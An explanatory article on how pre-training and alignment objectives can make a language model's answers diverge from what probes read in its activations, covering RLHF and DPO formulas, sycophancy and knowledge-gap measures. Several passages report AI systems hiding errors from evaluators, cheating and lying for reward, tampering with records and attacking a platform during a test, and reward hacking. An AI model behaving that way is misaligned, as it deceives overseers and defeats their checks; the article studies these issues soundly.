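# How pre-training and alignment objectives can separate what a language model knows from what it says

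## The two training stages and the claim about them

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers usually train one to be a chat assistant in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large collection of existing text. In the second stage, called alignment or post-training, it learns to produce answers that people prefer or that a grader marks as correct. Some researchers argue that these aims differ enough that the model retains facts it no longer uses in its answers. If they are right, a test based only on its answers will underestimate what the model knows.

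Suppose a user tells an assistant that Mercury must be the hottest planet because it is the closest to the Sun, and asks whether that is right. The assistant agrees and adds that sunlight weakens with distance, but the hottest planet is Venus. A researcher then records the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process text. She has already trained a simple classifier on statements about other subjects to tell true statements from false ones using only these numbers. With the user's remark still in the prompt, the classifier gives "Venus is the hottest planet" a high score and "Mercury is the hottest planet" a low one. The activations therefore distinguish the true answer from the false one, even though the assistant gave the false one.

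Researchers call this kind of agreement sycophancy. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) describes it as agreeing with a user's opinion even when the opinion contradicts factual knowledge.

Here, internal knowledge is what a researcher can read from a model's activations by a stated method. Expressed knowledge is what the model's answers show, or the probabilities it assigns to those answers. The knowledge-behaviour gap is the amount by which internal knowledge exceeds expressed knowledge. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) uses "know" in the same sense. A model knows whether a statement is true to the degree that a simple classifier can predict its truth from the model's activations. This use of "know" does not imply belief or awareness.

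### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

The pre-training objective is to predict the next token in existing text. At each position, training adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers often use 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert's *Lecture 1*, an introduction to post-training. Facts help with this task, because a model that has stored something about planets will better predict how a sentence about planets ends. But the objective rewards a good prediction of false text just as much. After "many people wrongly think that the hottest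 planet is", the best prediction is "Mercury".

The result is a base model, which has had only pre-training. It continues text, so it answers a question only if an answer is a likely continuation. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then mentioned the governor of Florida and John McCain, and went on to a string of web-page fragments. Tülu 3 405B, a model with post-training, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped. Both outputs contain the fact, but the base model's output is not much use as an answer.

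Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first step after pre-training. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. The method is similar to pre-training, but the text consists of replies that somebody chose as examples.

A reward model is a separate network that scores answers. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the chosen answer higher. In many current pipelines, another AI model makes some of the comparisons.

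Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this score to train the language model. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting version.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a fixed copy of the model as the baseline. The model does not need to generate new answers during training.

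Preference methods train against a judge that was itself learned from data. Reinforcement learning against an automatic grader replaces that judge with a program, which might compare a number with the known solution or run a test on a piece of code. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, uses this difference to divide post-training methods. GRPO, a common algorithm for training with an automatic grader, samples several answers to one prompt and scores each against the others.

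"Alignment objective" can refer to whatever any of these methods rewards, and an aligned model is a base model after such training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses the terms in much the same way, calling Llama-3-8B a base model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct an aligned one. "Aligned" describes how a model was trained and does not imply that it behaves well. Türkoğlu (2026) warns in *Large Language Models* that matching human preferences does not establish that a model is truthful or safe.

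The boundary between the stages is also less clear than their names suggest. Lambert notes that base models are becoming more flexible as developers improve the data mixture and add a "mid-training" phase towards the end of pre-training. Recent base models are therefore an imperfect guide to what training only to predict ordinary text would produce.

### What researchers read inside a model

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. At every token position, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added so far.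 What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

Two kinds of component write to the stream. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, and feed-forward layers, whose units are called neurons, work on each position separately. A neuron becomes active when the stream contains a certain pattern, and then adds its own vector to the stream, scaled by how active it is. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying and changing a model's internal computation, relays the common comparison with a memory, in which the pattern is the key and the added vector is the stored value. That comparison is one reason studies of factual knowledge so often look at neurons.

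After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability, and the difference between two logits is a logit margin. If the assistant may reply to the Mercury question only with YES or NO, and always picks the more probable token, the sign of the margin between them decides the reply. The margin depends only on the final vector's component along one direction. Information at right angles to that direction does not change the margin, so a network could carry a fact to its last layer without the fact affecting the choice between YES and NO.

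A direction is a line in activation space along which some property varies. Researchers can look for a truth direction by averaging the activations for many true statements and subtracting the average for many false ones. If the direction does represent truth, adding the resulting vector to the residual stream should push the model towards treating a statement as true. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) points out that a direction derived from one layer can be analysed across the whole model, because all layers share the residual stream.

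A linear probe is the simple classifier from the Mercury example. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical procedure. For every question, the researchers pair the prompt once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one, taken where possible from the model's own mistakes. They record the residual stream at the last token and, for each layer, fit a classifier that predicts from it whether the answer was correct. They then choose the layer whose probe does best on a development set and use that probe to score new questions. They never give the probe a label showing which answer the model itself would have given.

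A successful probe shows that a simple method can extract the information from the model's activations, but not that the model's own later layers extract it. As Zhang and colleagues put it, "Decodability is not causality". With enough training examples, a probe may even learn to solve the task itself from other information in the activations. Ablation tests causation more directly. The researcher removes a neuron or a direction from the computation, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, and observes how the output changes.

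Many results in this field are reported as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not determine the threshold between "true" and "false". A model could answer YES to every question and still have a high AUC on its logit margins if the margin in favor of YES is larger when YES is correct.

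### The claim in four parts

The argument that alignment separates knowledge from answers contains four statements, each of which could be true or false of a given model:

1. The pre-training objective and the alignment objective reward different things.
2. Knowledge from pre-training survives alignment.
3. The aligned model's behaviour fails to use some of that knowledge.
4. Alignment caused the failure.

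The two training stages clearly have different objectives. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls this an "objective mismatch", because capturing the statistics of language is a different goal from serving a particular user. But different objectives can still favour the same answer. A careful grader would reward "Venus", and an astronomy textbook in the pre-training data would also make that answer more likely. The difference in objectives also doesn't show whether stored facts survive alignment, because further training might overwrite them.

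To show that knowledge survived alignment, a researcher has to find it in both the aligned model and the base model it was trained from. A fact found only in the aligned model may have come from the fine-tuning data. Even a fact that survived may still be used in the model's answers, as when a model keeps what it learned about Venus and answers "Venus".

To show that a model fails to use what it knows, researchers need to compare its activations and answers on the same questions, under the same prompts. A high probe score alongside a wrong answer is initial evidence, but they still need to rule out that the probe detected something other than truth, such as how plausible a sentence sounds. They also need to test whether the signal could affect the output, using ablation or other interventions.

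Villuri and colleagues give an intuition for how alignment could separate a model's answer from the computation behind it. People prefer answers that are fluent, confident and agreeable, and training on these preferences does not directly supervise the model's internal states. This is plausible, but it does not establish that alignment is the cause, because pre-training does not directly supervise internal states either. It also scores only the last layer's output, and a base model may already carry information that its output does not reflect. *H-Neurons* (2025) examines whether neurons associated with hallucination, the production of false or unsupported statements, emerged in pre-training or whether alignment created them. Answering this requires the same measurements on the base model, but the two sets of measurements are hard to compare because a base model continues text while an aligned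 model replies, and a prompt that suits one may not suit the other.

Lambert favours what he calls the elicitation interpretation, in which post-training draws out abilities that a base model already has but shows poorly because it only continues text. On that view, the gap between what a model knows and what it says should be widest before alignment and smaller afterwards. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a study of political partisanship in one model, argues nearly the reverse, that alignment leaves the knowledge in place but cuts its path to the output. Both positions hold that the knowledge survives, but they disagree about whether alignment helps or hinders its expression. The answer may also differ between factual questions, such as those about planets, and political ones, where developers may want the model to hold back.

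So one can accept that a particular model has a gap and still deny that alignment made it.

### Ignorance, random error and deception

A wrong answer alone is poor evidence of a gap between what a model knows and what it says, since most wrong answers have more ordinary explanations. For example, the model may never have learned which planet is hottest. Then a probe should score the Venus and Mercury sentences about equally, and changing how the model answers won't bring out the missing fact. But equal scores don't prove that the model lacks the fact, because a linear probe can miss information that the network encodes in a more complicated form.

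An error can also be due to chance. Because tokens are sampled at random from the model's probabilities, a model that gives "Venus" a 90% probability will still sometimes produce "Mercury". Repeating the question can reveal such errors. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses consistency across repeated samples to estimate whether a model knows an answer. An error that appears in nearly every sample is unlikely to be due to chance, but determining whether it reflects a gap in the model's knowledge or a firmly learned mistake requires examining the model's activations.

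A mismatch between a model's activations and its answer is not enough to establish deliberate deception. To deceive someone is to state a falsehood in order to make them believe it, and the mismatch doesn't show whether the model had that aim. The Mercury reply could come from a trained habit of opening with agreement.

It could also come from a change of judgement. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines factual sycophancy as endorsing a claim that the model would otherwise recognise as false, because the user appears to support it, and asks whether the model is treating the user's claim as evidence, as a person might when they hear a confident assertion about something they half remember. If so, the activations may have moved towards Mercury along with the answer, and the reply would be wrong but would still match the model's internal state. It therefore matters that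 the researcher in the example took her reading with the user's remark in the prompt. A reading from a neutral version of the question would show only what the model computes when nobody has suggested an answer.

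## What each objective rewards, and where the two conflict

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave the difference between the two training objectives as a reason for doing alignment. The paper, from OpenAI, described InstructGPT, an early family of models trained with RLHF. It called the language modelling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and it used human feedback to correct this. Later critics accept the mismatch but find fault with the feedback. Both objectives have short formulas, so we can work out how much of either view follows from them.

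### Pre-training matches the frequencies of text

The pre-training loss, called cross-entropy, is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\Big[\sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of the training text, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

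Suppose that in the training text a certain opening is followed by "Venus", the correct answer, 70% of the time and by "Mercury" 30% of the time. A model that gives "Venus" a probability of $q$ has an average loss of $-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q)$. This is 0.69 at $q = 0.5$, 0.61 at $q = 0.7$, 0.76 at $q = 0.9$ and 1.39 at $q = 0.99$. The loss is lowest at exactly $q = 0.7$. A model that puts nearly all its probability on the correct answer therefore has a higher loss than one that reproduces the error rate of its sources.

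*Foundations of machine learning* (Kasy, 2027) gives the general argument. The expected loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the text's distribution and the model's, plus a constant that depends only on the text. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. It is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are the same, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies for every context.

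Pre-training rewards accurate prediction in every context, and the most likely next word varies between contexts. When a text names the hottest planet, the next word might be "Venus" in 99% of cases in an astronomy textbook, but in only 20% of cases after a forum post whose author has already mixed up the planets. A network that can tell these contexts apart will have a lower loss. Pre-training may therefore favour weights that represent both which planet is hottest and what kind of writer is likely to get it wrong. If so, a base model could represent the correct answer and still predict a wrong one when the context suggests that the writer would make the mistake.

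### From preferences to an aligned model

To train InstructGPT's reward model, Ouyang and colleagues showed their labelers, a team of about 40 contractors, between four and nine answers to a prompt and asked for a ranking. They split each ranking into pairs. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

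where $r$ is the reward model's score. Training with this loss turns the difference between two scores into the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that a labeler will prefer one answer to the other. A difference of 1 means that the labeler picks the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Accuracy affects the score only through its effect on what people pick.

Reinforcement learning then maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

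$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the penalty is there. Without it, the best possible model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, and this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the optimum is

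$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives each answer its probability under the reference model, multiplied by the exponential of the answer's reward over $\beta$ and divided by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Writing the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ gives $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Training can change only the second term, which reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

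Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward acts as the evidence, and the aligned model is the posterior. This evidence is about which answers score well, so updating on it improves a model's answers about planets only to the extent that accurate answers score better. On their reading, alignment can fail because developers specify the wrong target or because training doesn't reach it. A reward that favours agreement sets a wrong target, so a better optimiser would only bring the model closer to that wrong target.

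DPO aims at the same optimum by another route. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The loss for preference pairs depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z$ terms cancel. Putting the model in training in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

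If people prefer agreeable false answers, DPO will therefore raise their probability too.

### How a preferred falsehood overtakes the truth

In the earlier example of the user who thinks Mercury is the hottest planet, suppose the reference model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the accurate answer, Venus, and 0.3 to the false answer that agrees with the user. The rewards are 0 for the accurate answer and 1 for the false one, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

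The accurate answer keeps a weight of $0.7 \times e^0 = 0.7$, and the false answer has a weight of $0.3 \times e^2$, or about 2.22. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the false answer a probability of about 0.76 and the accurate one 0.24. The aligned model now usually answers Mercury, although the training gave it no new information about planets.

The same result is easier to interpret in log-odds:

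$$\ln \frac{\pi^*(\text{false})}{\pi^*(\text{true})} = \ln \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{false})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{true})} + \frac{r(\text{false}) - r(\text{true})}{\beta}$$

Alignment only adds a term to the old log-odds. In the example, adding 2 to −0.85 gives 1.15, which corresponds to a probability of 0.76 for the answer other than Venus. That answer becomes the more likely one once the reward difference divided by $\beta$ exceeds $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. The old preference for Venus is still part of the sum, so anyone who knew the reward term could subtract it and recover the original 0.7.

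Because the bonus is added to whatever was there before, its effect depends on how strongly the reference model favoured the truth. With the same rewards and the same $\beta$:

| Reference model's probability for the accurate answer | Old log-odds in its favour | Aligned model's probability for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.07 |

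A bonus of this size reverses every answer to which the reference model gave less than about 88%.

A small bias among raters can be enough to reverse a preference. At $\beta = 0.5$, reversing a 70:30 preference takes a reward difference of about 0.42, which in the reward model corresponds to labelers picking the agreeable answer 60% of the time. At $\beta = 0.05$, 51% would be enough.

These figures describe the optimum, but real training may stop well short of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from the reference. In one set of RLHF experiments, reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training, a pattern that Korbak and colleagues say their theory does not yet explain. InstructGPT also departs from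 the formula, because its main version mixed the pre-training loss back into reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues did this because RLHF alone had lowered performance on several public language benchmarks, and the mixture largely reversed the drop without making labelers like the answers less.

### When people or graders reward the wrong answer

The example simply assumed that the false answer scores higher. Whether it does so in practice depends on who or what is judging.

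Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed human preference data and found that matching the user's views was among the features that best predicted which answer people chose. They also found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. These findings support a positive reward difference on some questions, but they don't give a single value to use in the formula for every question. For many factual questions, the difference may well be negative.

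A judge who has no taste for flattery can also reward a false answer if they can't check it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes RLHF when evaluators see only part of the situation. In one example, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so an evaluator who sees no error has to guess whether the agent hid a failed installation or never attempted one. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely enough, hiding errors is the best policy under RLHF. Lang and colleagues calculated how suspicious the evaluator must be for the agent to switch to honest logging, and in simulation the agent switched exactly at that threshold.

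Lang and colleagues' main theorem covers cases in which the policy that looks best to the evaluator is not truly the best. Such a policy must have at least one of two faults. It may inflate its performance deceptively, looking better while increasing how much the evaluator overestimates it. Or it may "overjustify", sacrificing real performance to reduce how much the evaluator underestimates it. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next week's. The result extends to DPO. It assumes that what the evaluator sees is a fixed function of what happened and that the evaluator chooses noisily but rationally. It applies to policies that fully maximise the apparent reward, with no penalty for departing from a reference model.

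A factual question works in much the same way if the rater doesn't know the answer. Suppose a rater who is sincerely trying to reward accuracy is 80% sure that Mercury is the hottest planet, and scores each answer by how likely it seems to be right. "Mercury" gets a reward of 0.8 and "Venus" gets 0.2. With $\beta = 0.5$ and the same reference model, the probability of "Mercury" rises from 0.3 to about 0.59.

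Lang and colleagues assume that the agent sees everything, so in their setting it has information that the evaluator lacks. When a language model is asked a question about planets, a researcher would need to show that the model has such information.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that RLHF rewards the appearance of sincerity over accuracy, because raters like fluent, complete answers and mark down "I don't know". DeVilling uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, speech produced without regard to whether it is true, and also argues that truth has no influence on the reward.

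The essay reports no experiments, and that last step is too strong. A weaker claim does follow from the formulas, that accuracy counts only as far as raters notice and value it. Raters who know the answer or look it up will often choose the accurate one, and then accuracy does raise the reward. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to take truthfulness into account. But during training, they told labelers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when the two conflicted. Labelers put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

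DeVilling's examples also show a different failure from the Mercury reply. In one, an assistant with no access to shipping records tells a customer that a package will arrive in three to five business days. In another, an assistant without a clock states the exact time in Tokyo. Both assistants state things they don't know, whereas a knowledge-behaviour gap requires a model to know something it doesn't express. The same reward could produce both failures, but finding one is not evidence of the other.

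DeVilling usefully adds that a model's wording can mislead even when its probabilities are well calibrated. A model might give its answers to certain history questions a probability of 60%, be right on 60% of them, and still state every answer without qualification. Raters see whole sentences, so "Venus, I think" and "Venus" are separate answers with separate rewards.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has extended the worry from human raters to automatic graders. Before giving the Hinton Lectures in November 2026, he told reporters that RLHF is "extremely difficult to scale" and will probably break down at some point, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. Wiblin's introduction to the lectures, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), summarizes one of Christiano's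 arguments, that current training produces models that "want high scores" and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. In one case from the opening lecture, AI agents in a computer security test tampered with records and attacked the Hugging Face platform to get a good mark, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

This is good evidence that a reward can differ from what its designers intended. It is much weaker evidence that a model's answers leave knowledge unused, because an agent that breaks into a platform to improve its score seems to be using its knowledge to do so.

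### Three objections

**Next-token prediction does not directly reward truth either.** Cross-entropy pulls the model towards a mistake when most writers repeat it, so alignment is not the only source of error, although the example with the 70:30 reference model made it look that way. TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark by Lin, Hilton and Evans, consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if better prediction also meant better imitation of popular errors. Those models are now very old, but pre-training still uses the same objective.

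In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pre-training would cause errors even if the training text contained none. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of such birthdays appear only once in the training text, they expect a base model to get at least about a fifth of them wrong. They also argue that later stages let these errors persist, because most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

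The objection refutes the view that the base model's answer is what the model "really knows". The old term in the log-odds formula represents what the reference model was inclined to write, and its sign can be wrong. When it is, rewarding accuracy moves the answer towards the truth. If we swapped the two rewards for the original 70:30 model, the probability of the accurate answer would rise from 0.7 to about 0.95. Human feedback can make answers more truthful in practice too. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3.

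Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pre-training. In Kasy's formulation, the only difference apart from the choice of text is that fine-tuning counts the loss on the answer and not on the prompt. This makes it hard to attribute the gap between what a model knows and what it says to a contrast between prediction and reward. If 76% of the demonstrations gave the user's answer, Mercury, and 24% gave the correct answer, cross-entropy would be lowest for a model that answers Mercury 76% of the time. The KL-penalised reward produced the same distribution. Korbak and colleagues similarly describe both methods as reducing a divergence from some target distribution.

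So the target matters more than the form of the loss, but the form still matters. The KL-penalised objective has a term that keeps the model near its reference, which is why the old log-odds survive in the optimum. Supervised fine-tuning has no such term, so how much of the earlier model remains depends on how long training runs, how large its steps are and how far the demonstrations differ from what the model would have written.

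Predictive performance and human ratings also diverged during InstructGPT's supervised stage, which used a single loss. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model for 16 passes over the demonstrations. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, but people's ratings of its answers continued to improve.

**Alignment training can combine several objectives.** *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. Olmo 3, the open model that Kasy uses as an example, went through all three in turn. A verifiable reward for factual answers would favour the answer "Venus" no matter how much the user preferred "Mercury". If each stage takes the previous stage's model as its reference, the reward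 terms add up, so a later stage can cancel or worsen an earlier stage's bias.

Even the preferences used in a single training stage can conflict. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models, some on helpfulness comparisons, some on harmlessness comparisons and some on both. In each model, they identified the neurons with the highest average activation on the relevant data. The helpfulness and harmlessness models shared about half of these neurons, compared with 30% for random selections from the same layers.

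Setting the harmlessness neurons of a harmlessness model to zero lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 percentage points on average and slightly raised its accuracy on helpfulness tasks. In the models trained on both objectives, zeroing the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons specific to either objective lowered accuracy by little more than a point.

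To test whether the shared neurons affect both objectives in the same way, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the neurons' activations from each specialised model into the mixed one. They scored the result +1 when both copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 when they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, which is barely a conflict. The clear evidence of conflict is therefore limited to tasks about safety and refusal.

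One of Tanwar and Atanasova's tests bears more directly on truth, because it penalises models for preferring answers that look helpful but are misleading or poor. In one version of it, the helpfulness models chose the better answer only 23% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This gives some empirical support to DeVilling's suspicion that training on helpfulness rewards appearances. The harmlessness models scored 65%, which Tanwar and Atanasova interpret as greater robustness. But the same models chose the better answer in only 18% of easy chat comparisons, so they may give low scores to any answer that looks helpful, good or bad. Both kinds of model did poorly on a test of factual accuracy, at 28% and 33%. They were all built on GPT-2 or SmolLM2, which are tiny by current standards, and a large reward model may detect errors that these could not.

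### Predictions for the output, and open questions about the network

A researcher could test the derivation's predictions without examining the model's internals. If training rewarded agreement with the user, the model should be most likely to change its answer where the reference model was least certain. Taking the user's opinion out of the prompt should remove the bonus for agreement and restore the original answer. Accuracy should fall less on questions that raters can easily check.

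Suppose users propose claims, the assistant replies YES or NO, and the reward gives every YES the same bonus. The logit margin for YES then rises by the same amount on every claim. This can turn many replies into YES, but it leaves the AUC unchanged because the claims keep their order. A researcher who counted answers would find a large loss of expressed knowledge that ranking the probabilities would not show. If the bonus varied from claim to claim, the order could change and the AUC could also fall.

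Applying the formula requires measuring the reward difference on real factual questions, how close a given training run came to the optimum, and the reference model's answer. The right reference is often not the base model. InstructGPT's penalty, for example, kept it near the supervised fine-tuned model, so the old log-odds wouldn't reflect any knowledge that supervised fine-tuning had already removed from the answers.

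The formula also applies to one prompt at a time, so it can't be used to predict what the model will do on prompts unlike those in training. In experiments, trained behavior has sometimes spread to unrelated prompts and sometimes not. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts a 2025 study in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and the model became malicious on unrelated subjects. In August 2026, by the same account, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the tasks they found easiest to cheat on. It cheated freely on graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading. It did worse on those tests only when the researchers both told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view. A habit of agreeing with users might likewise spread to all factual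 questions or stay limited to prompts that resemble the training data.

The formula also doesn't determine a model's activations, because it describes only output probabilities, and very different networks can produce the same probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues faced this problem in practice in 2022. They wanted to measure honesty, which would have required comparing what the model said with what it "believed", but they wrote that "we can't infer its beliefs" and measured whether its statements were true instead.

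An aligned model could therefore give "Mercury" a probability of 0.76 because it has learned to agree with users, or because the user's remark has also shifted its activations. Either model would reach the optimum exactly, but a researcher would find a gap between what the model knows and what it says only if its activations still favoured Venus.

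## Measuring what a model knows apart from what it says

Suppose an aligned model answers "Mercury" and a researcher wants to know whether its activations still favour Venus. She collects several right and wrong candidate answers to each of a set of questions with known answers. She then scores every candidate twice, once from the model's outputs, usually by the probability the model gives it, and once from the activations, usually with a linear probe. If the activation scores separate right from wrong better than the output scores do, the model has a knowledge-behaviour gap on those questions.

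Published estimates of the gap between what a model knows and what it says range from zero to nearly 40 percentage points. They vary partly because the models and questions differ, and partly because researchers set up the comparison differently.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave this procedure an exact form. They define a model's knowledge of a question as the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. For a question $q$ with a set $A$ of correct answers and a set $W$ of plausible wrong ones,

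$$K(q; S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\big]$$

$S$ is any method of scoring an answer using the model, and the bracket equals 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 if it doesn't. $K$ depends on the scoring method, so a model has one value of $K$ when answers are scored from its outputs and another when they are scored from its activations. The full definition also averages over different phrasings of the question.

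Take the question "Which planet is the hottest?" with two correct candidates and three incorrect ones, which makes six pairs. The scores here are invented:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Model's probability of producing it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | No | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Venus | Yes | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| The planet Venus | Yes | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Mars | No | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Jupiter | No | 0.01 | 0.06 |

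The output probabilities rank both correct answers above Mars and Jupiter but below Mercury, so four of the six pairs are in the right order and $K$ is 0.67. The probe ranks all six pairs correctly, so its $K$ is 1. The gap is 0.33, or 50% of the output score. Random scores would give an average $K$ of 0.5 and would rank all six pairs correctly one time in ten, so a single question is weak evidence and researchers average over many.

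$K$ can be below 1 even when the model usually answers correctly. If we swapped the probabilities of "Venus" and "Mercury", the model would usually give the right answer, but "The planet Venus" would still score below "Mercury" and $K$ would be 0.83. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A model can therefore show a gap on a question it answers well.

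This measure is close to an AUC, but it compares answers to one question at a time. If right answers come mostly from easy questions and wrong ones from hard questions, a score that tracks only question difficulty can have a high AUC over a whole dataset. That score could not separate Venus from Mercury as answers to the same question.

Gekhman and colleagues give a real example, the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Google's Gemma 2 9B model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012, and in 1,000 attempts it never produced "Volvo Buses". Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. The correct answer ranked higher in three of the pairs by output probability and in all eight by the probe's score.

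The probe's scores in this example were low, at 0.465 for "Volvo Buses" and 0.080 for "Volvo". With a cut-off of 0.5, it would have rejected all six candidates. Like an AUC, $K$ does not depend on a cut-off. This also has an advantage, because misplaced cut-offs account for many apparent gaps between probes and yes-or-no replies.

### How large the gap is

For the full study, Gekhman and colleagues asked each model about 1,700 questions, each about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. They picked these subjects because the answers are hard to guess and leave little room for dispute. For each question, they generated one answer by choosing the most probable token at every step, then sampled another 1,000. A different language model judged each answer against the recorded one. The researchers checked 1,080 of these verdicts by hand and estimated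 that over 99% of all verdicts were right, although most were for answers that were easy to reject. For questions about manufacturers, about 9% of the answers the judge accepted were wrong.

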